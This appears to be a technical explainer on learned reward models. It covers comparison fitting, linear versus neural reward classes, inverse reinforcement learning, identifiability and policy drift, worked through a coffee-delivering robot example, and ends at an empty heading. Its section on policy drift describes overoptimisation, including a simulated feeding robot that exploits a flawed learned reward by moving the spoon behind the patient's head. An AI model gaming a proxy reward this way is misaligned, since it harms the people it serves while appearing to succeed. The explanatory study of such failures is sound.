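# Reward Model Expressiveness, Learned Reward Fidelity and Policy Drift

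## What a reward model is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a function gives the outcome a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A programmer can write down the exact reward for a board game, but nobody can do so for driving politely or answering a question well. Engineers instead fit a function, called a reward model, to human data, usually demonstrations of the task or comparisons in which a person picks the better of two attempts. They use reward models to train robots and the language models behind chatbots, and any mistake in the reward model becomes part of what the system is trained to do.

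### A robot that delivers coffee

Take a robot that carries coffee across an office. At every moment it is in some *state*: its position and speed, the tilt of the cup, the whereabouts of the people nearby. It then takes an *action*, such as a change of speed or direction. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Every step earns a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, which is the discounted total:

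G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rewards stay significant for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the effective *horizon*. A discount factor of 0.99 gives about 100 steps. The horizon in seconds depends on how often the robot acts. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95 give a horizon of two seconds. With those settings, a collision five seconds away counts for about 8% as much as a collision now.

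*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same terms to language models, with some changes. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole reply, and one reply is usually a complete episode with no discounting. Horizon becomes an issue only when training covers many turns.

The *true reward* is the function that scores the robot's behaviour by how well it matches the way the office staff really want their coffee delivered. Nobody has access to this function, except in experiments where researchers write it themselves. The robot trains on a *proxy reward*, which is either written by hand or learned, and a learned proxy is called a reward model.

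The simplest proxies start from *features*, which are measured quantities, and multiply each by a *weight*. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this form for a simulated robot arm that carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The features that matter are the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person and how upright the cup stays. The reward for a whole trip is each feature's total times its weight, all added up. Such a weighted sum is a *linear reward*. For the office robot, suppose the true reward of a trip, ignoring discounting, is

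R = −1 × minutes − 5 × spills − 0.2 × seconds within a metre of someone.

A route through the kitchen takes two minutes, causes no spills and includes 15 seconds close to people, so it scores −5. A route round the outside takes four minutes and passes nobody, so it scores −4, and the staff slightly prefer it.

A model's *reward class* is the set of reward functions it can represent. For a model with those three features, the class contains every function that can be produced by changing the weights. A neural network that reads raw sensor data has a far larger class. *Expressiveness* is how large and varied the class is, and for a neural network of a given size it is usually called *capacity*.

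### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The staff could not state their weights if asked, but they can watch two trips and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to rewards:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(B) − R(A)))

The outside route scores 1 higher than the kitchen route, so the probability that a staff member prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 when two trips score equally and about 0.95 when the gap is 3.

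A program fits the reward model by searching for the weights, or the network parameters, that make the recorded choices most probable under the formula. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. If 73 out of 100 viewers pick the outside route, the fitted reward gap is ln(73/27), just under 1.

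The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every trip's score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A reward model's score of 7 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another score. The formula also assumes that a single scale lies behind the choices. If staff prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases the procedure returns the closest match to the real choice frequencies that the model allows, weighting each pair of options by how often it appears in the data. The fitted reward therefore depends partly on which trips the designers chose to show.

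### Four sources of error

**The model class cannot express the true reward.** Suppose people mind a robot near them only when it moves fast. No weighted sum of closeness and speed can represent that preference. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) treats any finite list of features as a truncation of an infinite collection, so the choice of list determines which rewards a robot can learn. A neural network can represent more rewards, but not necessarily the true one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that for language models it generally cannot. One difficulty is that there is no single human to model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators and between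 annotators and researchers. A single reward function fitted to people who disagree ends up favoring the majority's preferences.

**There are too few data.** If ten comparisons include no trip with a spill, the spill weight could be almost anything. More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in an idealised model that the true reward gained from M comparisons grows no faster than the square root of log M, however far training moves the policy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that ceiling by roughly 40%. They also fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to as many as 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. A curve proportional to the square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

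**Several rewards can fit the same data.** If every trip that came near people also went through the kitchen, "avoid people" and "avoid the kitchen" explain the choices equally well, and a million more trips of the same sort would not separate them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) maps how much of this ambiguity remains even with infinite data. Some of it is harmless. For instance, if Φ assigns any number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't change the best policy, because the additions cancel along a trip, apart from a constant fixed by the starting state. The kitchen ambiguity is harmless only until people gather somewhere else, such as the corridor, where the two rewards favor different routes.

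**The assumed model of the human is wrong.** If a viewer never looks at the cup, a learner that assumes full attention will infer that the viewer doesn't mind spills. Feedback from careful viewers can also produce a wrong reward model. In an example from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, evaluators always value one kind of action at 1. They value another kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merit in the other 60% and value it at 0. Most comparisons favour the first kind, although the second has a higher average value of 4. Demonstrations can mislead a learner too. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because a better one is out of view. A learner that assumes near-rational behaviour concludes that the nearby reward cannot be much worse than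 the other.

How much a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward depends partly on where the model is wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that, for tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a contrived case in which the person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. They also proved a more favourable result under a smoothness condition, which requires roughly that an action that becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises never becomes more likely again as it rises further. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most a constant times the error in the human model, so better human models yield better rewards. Some ordinary-looking problems violate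 this condition, including a simple navigation example in the paper. In experiments with gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, using both simulated biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward.

Comparisons have a worse problem, which combines ambiguity with a wrong model of the human. Suppose the log-odds of choosing i over j are β(vᵢ − vⱼ) + η, where v is the reward, β is how much attention the viewer pays and η is a default leaning towards one option. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if β and η may differ from pair to pair, any reward fits any set of choice frequencies, given suitable values of η. Neither a larger network nor more comparisons of the same kind can solve this. It requires some independent way to measure or influence attention, and Merker and colleagues try to influence it by telling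 people which feature to watch before each comparison. In their user study, these explanations significantly improved the recovered reward.

### Wrong weights and missing terms

A proxy is *misweighted* if it has the right features but the wrong weights, and it has an *omission* if it lacks a feature, or an interaction between features, on which the true reward depends. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives examples of both. In a traffic simulation, the true reward depends on commuting time and acceleration, and a misweighted proxy gives acceleration too small a penalty. In a simulated epidemic, the true reward depends on health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, and the proxy omits the political cost. The paper classes the epidemic case as an "ontological" error, a category that also includes using one measure in place of another,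 such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy has an error of scope if it measures the right quantity in only part of the domain, such as on highways but not on local streets.

In the office example, suppose the proxy subtracts 0.05 for each second near people instead of 0.2. The kitchen route now scores −2.75 and the outside route −4, so the robot goes through the kitchen. If the proxy omits the feature altogether, the scores are −2 and −4, and the robot makes the same choice. Nobody could tell the two errors apart by watching the robot choose between these routes. If the kitchen were so crowded that crossing it meant more than 40 seconds near people, the robot with the wrong weight would switch to the outside route, but the robot with the missing feature never would. Further comparisons can correct the wrong weight by raising it towards 0.2, but no number of them can put a weight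 on something the model does not measure.

### Fidelity, regret and policy drift

*Fidelity* is how well a learned reward agrees with the true reward over a stated set of situations. A common measure is the share of comparisons that the model ranks correctly. *Regret* is the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one available. The kitchen robot earns −5 when it could have earned −4, so its regret is 1.

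An inaccurate reward model can still produce the right behavior. In the office example, a weight of 0.14 on closeness is 30% too low, but the robot still goes round the outside. At 0.13 it goes into the kitchen, which the weight was meant to prevent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proved that some errors even help. Scoring a mediocre output too low sometimes makes true reward rise faster, because it keeps training from stalling around that output. Whether a given error helps or hurts depends partly on the policy that training starts from.

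Engineers fit a reward model to comparisons of an early policy's behaviour, and training then moves the policy away from that behaviour. This movement is called *policy drift*. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrank together. The reward model relied on the signed difference. Training then led the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where the learned score kept rising.

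More data from the early policy would not necessarily have prevented this. Ackermann and colleagues show that when the model class does not contain the true reward, the best approximation for the early policy's behaviour is generally not the best one for a later policy's, even with unlimited comparisons.

The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*, the average of log(P/Q) over the new policy's actions, where P is an action's probability under the new policy and Q is its probability under the old one. If the robot used to take the kitchen route half the time and now takes it 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If the two policies are identical, it is zero. Research papers usually call drift "distribution shift" and its harmful result "overoptimisation" or "Goodhart's law", after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Aouad and colleagues define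 overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Drift is not a fault in itself, because a policy has to change its behaviour to learn.

Someone building a reward first chooses the reward class, which determines which errors are possible. They then need to find the errors that the chosen class actually makes and predict how much harm those errors will do once a policy is optimised against them over the task's horizon. Testing the reward before policy training can catch some of these errors with little effort, but it can't cover behaviour that does not exist yet, so training also needs a limit on how far the policy can move.

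## Choosing between hand-chosen features and a neural network

The coffee robot's designers must choose a reward class before they fit anything. The smallest reasonable class is the set of linear functions of their three hand-chosen features.

A somewhat larger class lets features interact. The learner builds logical combinations, such as "near a person and moving fast", and gives each its own weight. A *Gaussian process* allows smoother reward functions. It stores reward values for a set of reference points and scores every other state by interpolating from the points with the most similar features. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* learns those values from demonstrations and recommends the states the demonstrator visited as a simple choice of reference points.

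A neural network given the same three features can approximate almost any function of them. A network can also take raw observations, such as camera images, but then it has to learn what a spill looks like as well as how bad it is.

The choice of features matters as well as the form of the function. If no feature measures noise, neither a weighted sum nor a neural network on those features can penalise it. But a weighted sum can represent any reward if every state-action pair has its own feature, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

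### Matching feature expectations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from behaviour. Abbeel and Ng used the example of highway driving, which they could do competently, though they did not believe they could write down the weights that a good driver puts on speed, following distance and choice of lane. Their method avoids having to specify these weights by matching the demonstrating driver's total for each feature.

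Let φ(s) be the list of feature values in state s. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the average discounted totals of those features:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Without discounting, the robot's kitchen route has feature expectations of 2 minutes, 0 spills and 15 seconds near people. A policy that takes the kitchen or the outside route with equal probability has expectations of 3 minutes, 0 spills and 7.5 seconds near people.

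If the true reward is linear, with weights w, those weights are the same at every step and can move outside the sum. The expected return of π is therefore w·μ(π), the feature expectations multiplied by their weights and added up. Now suppose a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ(E). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap in true return is

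|w·μ(π) − w·μ(E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖ ≤ ε,

provided the weights are on a scale where their length ‖w‖ is at most 1. The bound holds for every such w at once, so the learner can match the expert's true return without ever finding out the weights. The expert doesn't have to be optimal either.

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from a random one. Each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights and adds it to the collection. Once no weights give the expert a margin above ε, some random mixture of the collected policies matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε. They proved an upper bound on the number of rounds that is roughly proportional to the number of features k.

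They also proved that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 5% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, this is about 11,500 demonstrations with three features and 400,000 with 64. In practice the method needed far fewer. On a simulated grid with 64 regional features, it came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, and it needed even fewer when given only the features that carried reward. In a driving simulator, it reproduced each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, including one that aimed at other cars.

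Suppose the true reward is only nearly linear, equal to w·φ(s) plus a leftover term whose size never exceeds e in any state. Abbeel and Ng state that the policy then does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to e. They omit the constant, which is easy to work out. Over a whole trip, the leftover can add or subtract at most e/(1 − γ). It may raise the expert's total and lower the learner's, so the extra loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, that is 2 points out of a possible 100. This bound is reassuring when the leftover is small everywhere, but it doesn't help when the features miss something rare and serious, because e is the largest error in any state.

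The guarantee covers the policy but not the weights, as Abbeel and Ng note. In the driving experiment, the weights still mostly made sense. The weight on collisions was −0.077 when learned from the demonstration of careful driving, +0.234 from the one that aimed at other cars, and almost zero from the one that stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars.

### The maximum-entropy version

Many policies can match the same feature expectations, and many weights can explain the same policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes every behaviour optimal.

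Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice of policy with a rule from statistics. Among all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrated feature totals, they took the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. When actions have predictable results, it has a simple form:

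P(path) = e^R(path) / Z

Here R(path) is the weighted sum of the path's feature totals, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. With only two paths, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model extends the earlier model of pairwise choices to choices among all available paths. It also allows for imperfect demonstrators, who sometimes choose worse paths but do so less often than they choose better ones.

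Fitting adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction of each adjustment, is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights. Suppose people carry the coffee themselves for a while and take the outside route on 73% of trips. The fit starts from weights of −1 per minute and 0 per second near people, which give the outside route a probability of only 12%. The expected time near people is then 13.2 seconds per trip, against about 4 in the demonstrations, so the closeness weight goes down. The expected trip length is 2.24 minutes, against 3.46 in the demonstrations, so the penalty on minutes shrinks a little. With small steps, the weights settle at about −0.97 per minute and −0.20 per second, close to the true values of −1 and −0.2.

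That success is partly luck. If both weights start at zero, the same procedure ends at about +0.009 per minute and −0.065 per second. These weights reproduce the 73% exactly, but they slightly reward extra minutes instead of penalizing them. This reward would rank a new ten-minute route that avoided everyone above the four-minute one. Because the data contain only two routes, the demonstrations determine only one combination of the two weights, and the starting point determines the rest.

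Ziebart and colleagues fitted weights for 22 road features to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest route. The weights were also readable because they could be converted to seconds of driving. For example, each extra road segment counted the same as 1.4 extra seconds. Anyone who knows the city can dispute such a weight, and an engineer can change it.

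### Replacing the weights with a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept this model of behaviour and put a neural network in place of the weighted sum. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The network computes a reward for every state from its features.
2. A planning algorithm works out the maximum-entropy policy for those rewards.
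3. The program calculates how often that policy visits each state.
4. It subtracts these visits from the demonstrator's. The difference is the error signal, positive where the demonstrator goes more often than the policy does.
5. Backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, passes the signal back through the layers and adjusts every parameter θ.

Written out, with r(s) for the network's output, the gradient is

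Σₛ (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ.

In a linear reward, the derivative of r(s) with respect to a weight is the value of that weight's feature in s. The sum then becomes demonstrated feature totals minus expected feature totals, which is Ziebart's gradient. Linear maximum-entropy learning is therefore the special case of a single-layer network. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) showed that the same gradient applies to any reward with adjustable parameters, and that economists had independently developed an equivalent method in the 1980s.

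An update's effect on other states is easier to predict with hand-chosen features than with a neural network. In the coffee example, the first policy goes through the kitchen on 88% of trips and the demonstrators on 27%, so the signal at the kitchen door is −0.61. A linear model can respond only by changing the weights on its features, and anyone can calculate how that changes the reward in every other state. A network lowers the reward at the kitchen door and in any other states that depend on the same parameters, but no one can tell which states those are by inspecting the network.

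Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the classes on simulated grids, using demonstrators who made 30% of their moves at random. In a test called Objectworld, a square has positive reward if it is close to objects of two particular colours and negative reward if it is close only to the first. The linear model captured this reward poorly. A Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. The network was also slightly more prone to overfitting when they added colours irrelevant to the reward.

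A second test, Binaryworld, reversed the ranking of the flexible methods. Each square is red or blue, and the reward is positive if exactly four of the nine squares in a neighbourhood are blue and negative if exactly five are. The network recovered this rule accurately. The Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations because it assumes that similar features mean similar rewards, and here neighbourhoods that differ in a single square can have opposite rewards. Logical combinations also did badly, since representing the rule would take 512 of them, one for every possible neighbourhood.

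A deeper network given the raw map instead of prepared features needed more demonstrations but approached the same performance. In these grids, the prepared features contained everything the reward depended on, so learning features could only increase the amount of data needed. A camera image of an office, however, may contain things that affect the reward but that no one thought to include as features.

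Needing more data is a serious drawback when every demonstration takes a person's time. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, argued that most deep networks need too much data to be practical for inverse reinforcement learning. They proposed stacking Gaussian processes in layers to learn new features while tracking uncertainty, and reported better results than earlier methods on Objectworld, Binaryworld and a driving task. Wulfmeier and colleagues expected the problem to fade as robots collected their own data. Both views can be right, because how hard it is to get enough data depends on where the demonstrations come from.

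### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

The two sets of weights that both gave a 73% preference for the outside route are a small example of *partial identifiability*, meaning ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data. A larger reward class makes this ambiguity much greater.

If the office is divided into 100 squares and the robot chooses among five moves, a reward that scores every combination of square, move and next square has 50,000 entries. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts at least 49,599 independent directions in which such a reward can vary without changing the expected return of any policy. Most of this freedom is trivial, because when a move can lead to several squares, only the average reward matters. A reward that depends only on the current square and the move has 500 entries. According to *Identifiability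 and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022), perfect knowledge of one maximum-entropy expert's policy still leaves one free number per square, or 100 degrees of freedom out of 500.

Those free numbers are the values of Φ in the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that two rewards lead to the same maximum-entropy policy if and only if they differ by such a term, averaged over the possible next states. A flexible network can represent almost any such term, but a weighted sum of minutes, spills and seconds usually can't, so the linear class leaves fewer rewards to choose from.

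Skalse's 2025 thesis, also called *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that restricting the class of rewards can never increase the ambiguity and may reduce it. This follows directly from the definitions, but it assumes that the true reward is in the smaller class. If it is not, the smaller class may contain no sensible reward that fits the behaviour. Suppose staff walk slowly past colleagues and quickly along empty corridors. A single weight on speed would have to be negative near colleagues and positive in empty corridors, so only a weight of zero makes both choices optimal. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves a general version for a class of decision problems with linear structure. If no plane through feature space separates the actions an expert takes from those the expert avoids, the only linear reward consistent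 with the expert is zero everywhere.

A leftover shaping term is harmless in the office where people gave the demonstrations, but it can do harm if the office changes. Skalse's thesis proves that, under many standard models of behaviour, for every true reward there is another that fits the demonstrations equally well but favours different behaviour when the environment's dynamics or the discount factor changes.

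Changes of this kind can also supply the missing information. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that demonstrations from two agents who share a reward, but face different dynamics or discount the future differently, can determine that reward up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues turned the condition for this into a calculation that designers can run beforehand, and found that the condition is easier to satisfy with fewer features. For the coffee robot, this would mean recording trips before and after a door closes for building work. Some gaps remain with any number of experts. Demonstrations can't reveal a reward for sunshine, for example, because the weather changes regardless of what the agent does. This gap is harmless, since no policy can bring about sunshine.

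### Recovering a reward from a flexible class

If the reward is unrestricted, setting it to the logarithm of the probability that the expert chooses each action gives a perfect fit. For the coffee trips, the rewards are ln 0.73 = −0.31 for the outside route and ln 0.27 = −1.31 for the kitchen. The gap is 1, as in the true reward, so the model reproduces the staff's behaviour perfectly even though it doesn't represent time or people. A good fit to the demonstrations is therefore no evidence that a flexible model has found the reasons behind them.

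*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this trivial answer the first step of a recovery method. A classifier estimates the probability π(a|s) that the expert takes action a in state s. The designers then add an assumption that fixes the average reward in each state: they choose a reference distribution over actions, μ(a|s), and state the average reward g(s) that it earns. (This μ is a distribution, unrelated to feature expectations.) A simple choice is to say that standing still always earns zero. Ordinary regression then solves

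Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ comes from the reference distribution. The recovered reward is Q(s, a), minus its average over the reference actions in s, plus g(s). Under the maximum-entropy model this is the only reward that fits both the behaviour and the assumption.

In a simulation with 2,500 recorded trajectories, the method's mean squared error stayed below 0.5 as the number of actions rose from 5 to 40. An earlier method, DeepPQR, learns only from the moments when the expert takes one reference action. Those moments became rarer as the number of actions grew, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4. However, the new method's error bound grows with the horizon. The bound also loosens when the expert almost never takes some actions, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate.

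The recovered reward is unique because of the assumption about standing still, which the demonstrations can't check. If staff dislike a robot parked in a doorway, the recovered reward is wrong by a shaping term. This error doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same office, and even the log-probabilities alone rank those policies correctly if the staff behave as the maximum-entropy model assumes. The error does matter for predicting behaviour in a new building or interpreting the reward as an account of what people want. Direct measurements can replace part of the assumption. In a test with 20 actions, a separate set of 5,000 trajectories with observed outcomes but no recorded actions cut the error from 0.44 to 0.21.

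Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning instead trains one network to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's and splits that network's score into a reward and a shaping term. Few robots meet all four conditions that Kang finds necessary for this split to recover the true reward: the reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

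### Which conditions favour which class

For the coffee robot, with a few dozen demonstrations and three concerns that everyone can name, the linear reward is the better starting point. Its designers can read the weights, notice that the penalty for taking time is missing, and restore it by hand. To correct a network, they would have to find or collect examples of the mistake, retrain, and check that nothing else had changed. The case for a network gets stronger as the data become more plentiful and varied, and as evidence grows that people care about something the features can't express. The same trade-offs apply when the data are comparisons instead of demonstrations, although language models offer further options, such as written scoring rubrics.

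| Reward class | Data needed | Reading and correcting it | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on chosen features | Least | Easy: one number per concern | Few demonstrations; known concerns that add up |
| Logical combinations of features | Little if the rules are few | Fairly easy while the rules are few | Preferences with clear conditions, such as "near and fast" |
| Gaussian process on features | Little if the reward is smooth | Hard to read, but can report its uncertainty | Few demonstrations; similar states deserve similar rewards |
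| Network on features | More | Hard: correction means retraining | Many varied demonstrations; complete features that interact in complex ways |
| Network on raw observations | Most | Hardest: the features are also learned | Abundant data; important qualities that nobody can list or measure |

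## What a reward model that is too simple gets wrong

A linear reward suits the coffee robot only if the staff's preferences are close to a weighted sum of its three features. If they aren't, fitting still produces weights without any warning. These weights give the linear reward closest to the true reward on the training data, so they depend on which trips the designers recorded.

### Weights that depend on the recorded trips

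Suppose again that the staff mind having the robot near them only when it moves fast, and that each such moment subtracts one point. The designers fit a linear reward, with one weight for nearness and one for speed, by *least squares*, which means they choose the weights that give the smallest average squared error.

If nearness and speed vary independently in the recordings, the best weight on nearness is the negative of the fraction of the time the robot moved fast. The weight is −0.5 for a robot that moved fast half the time and −0.1 for a more cautious robot that did so a tenth of the time. A policy trained on the cautious robot's data would therefore spend up to five times as long near people to save the same number of minutes, even though the staff had the same preferences in both cases and never made a mistake. No single weight is correct, because the true penalty for nearness is 1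 at high speed and 0 at low speed.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, define the best linear approximation as the weights β that minimise

E[(μ(X) − β·X)²],

where X is the list of features and μ(X) is the true average response to them. The average runs over the features as they occur in the data. If μ is linear, the same β is best for any data. If μ is curved or contains an interaction, a different mix of situations generally gives a different β. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes that the effect is stronger with several features than with one. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses this dependence as the definition of a misspecified model, for all types of regression.

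Under that definition, designers can easily check a model by fitting the weights separately to the slow trips and the fast trips. In the example, the weight on nearness is 0 for the slow trips and −1 for the fast ones, which reveals the missing interaction. A difference is meaningful only if it exceeds the sampling error, and the usual formula for that error is unreliable when the model is too simple. Buja and colleagues show that when a linear model approximates a nonlinear truth, its weights vary from sample to sample even if the responses contain no noise. In their regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the corrected standard errors ranged from about 0.6 to 1.8 times the usual ones. Designers can easily apply one of the corrections to a reward model by repeatedly drawing whole observations at random with replacement, refitting the model to each sample and measuring how much the weights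 vary.

When trained on comparisons, a reward model that is too simple also fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if the model class contains the true choice probabilities, unlimited data recover them for every pair that appears, however rarely.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which a reward class that is too simple ranks the best response last. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats how far training raises or lowers a response's probability as that response's reward, so a policy with few parameters can represent only a limited set of rewards. In the example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the policy has a single parameter, which restricts its rewards to roughly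 the form (α, −α, 0).

If almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, the fit reproduces their gap of 1 by setting α close to 1, which makes the three rewards about 1, −1 and 0. The best response ranks last, and the trained policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, α would be about −0.43, and the best response would rank first, but the other two would be in the wrong order. The example assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the true reward, so more data in the same proportions would not help.

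Even when all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank a worse option above the best one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* constructs an example with three pairs, in which this happens because the fit ignores how attention varies.

### A weight that stands in for a missing feature

A reward model that leaves out an interaction between features still has the features themselves. Leaving out a feature entirely distorts the model's weights, because the missing feature is correlated with those that remain.

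Take two qualities of a trip: how smoothly the robot drives, x₁, and how level it holds the cup, x₂. Both are on scales with a variance of 1, and the true reward is x₁ + x₂. The robot has no tilt sensor, so the reward model sees only x₁. In the recorded trips the two qualities have a correlation of 0.8, because smooth driving usually keeps the cup level. The least-squares weight on x₁ is its covariance with the reward divided by its variance:

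w = Cov(x₁, x₁ + x₂) / Var(x₁) = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

The weight on smoothness includes 1 for smoothness itself and 0.8 for the level cup that tends to come with it. In general, if the true reward is bx₁ + cx₂, and x₂ rises by f on average for each unit of x₁, a model that omits x₂ gives x₁ a weight of b + cf. Statisticians call the extra term cf *omitted-variable bias*. It is zero only if x₂ doesn't affect the reward (c = 0) or has no linear relationship with x₁ (f = 0).

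The fitted model looks good because x₁ alone accounts for 90% of the variation in the true reward. If the correlation were zero, the weight would be unbiased, but the model would account for only 50% of the variation and the designers would suspect that something was missing. A strong positive correlation therefore increases the bias and makes it harder to notice. Fitting the model to comparisons would produce a similar bias. If both qualities are normally distributed, a Bradley–Terry fit gives a weight of about 1.6, a little lower because the part of the omitted quality that x₁ doesn't predict makes people's choices look noisier.

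A weight of 1.8 is right for predicting the reward of trips like the recorded ones, but it gives wrong predictions once a policy changes x₁ without the usual change in x₂. Suppose training produces an arm movement that cancels out bumps but tilts the cup, so that each unit gained in x₁ lowers x₂ by 2. The model predicts a gain of 1.8 per unit of x₁, while the true reward changes by 1 − 2 = −1. The designers have to add x₂ to the model, because even with the unbiased weight of 1 it would still predict a gain of 1 per unit.

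Fitting the smooth and rough trips separately would not have exposed this problem, because with normally distributed qualities the best weight is 1.8 in both groups. The best weight changes only if the relationship between x₁ and x₂ changes, so the designers would need to compare settings where that relationship differs, such as carpet and tile, or full and half-full cups.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put an upper limit on the damage when the true reward is linear but the learner sees only some of its features. Scale the true weights so that their vector has length 1. The *teaching risk* ρ is then the length of the part that belongs to the unseen features. In the example, the scaled weights are 0.71 and 0.71, so ρ is 0.71. If the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within ε on the features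 it sees, the gap in true return is at most

ε + ρD,

where D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, counting all the features. If nothing that matters is missing, ρ is zero and the bound shrinks to ε, which is the guarantee that Abbeel and Ng proved.

Haug and colleagues show how bad the result can be with a corridor of five cells, whose rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy heads right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. Its mirror image heads left and moves between the two worst cells. From a random starting cell, both policies have the same expected total of visits to the middle cell, so a learner that matches the demonstrated total perfectly may end up with either policy.

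A teacher who knew about this blind spot could limit the damage by demonstrating a mediocre policy that moves between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour. The mirror image of that policy is bad, but not as bad as the mirror image of the optimal policy. Haug and colleagues instead recommend giving the learner more features, choosing at each step the one that lowers the teaching risk most.

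### The cost of a missing interaction

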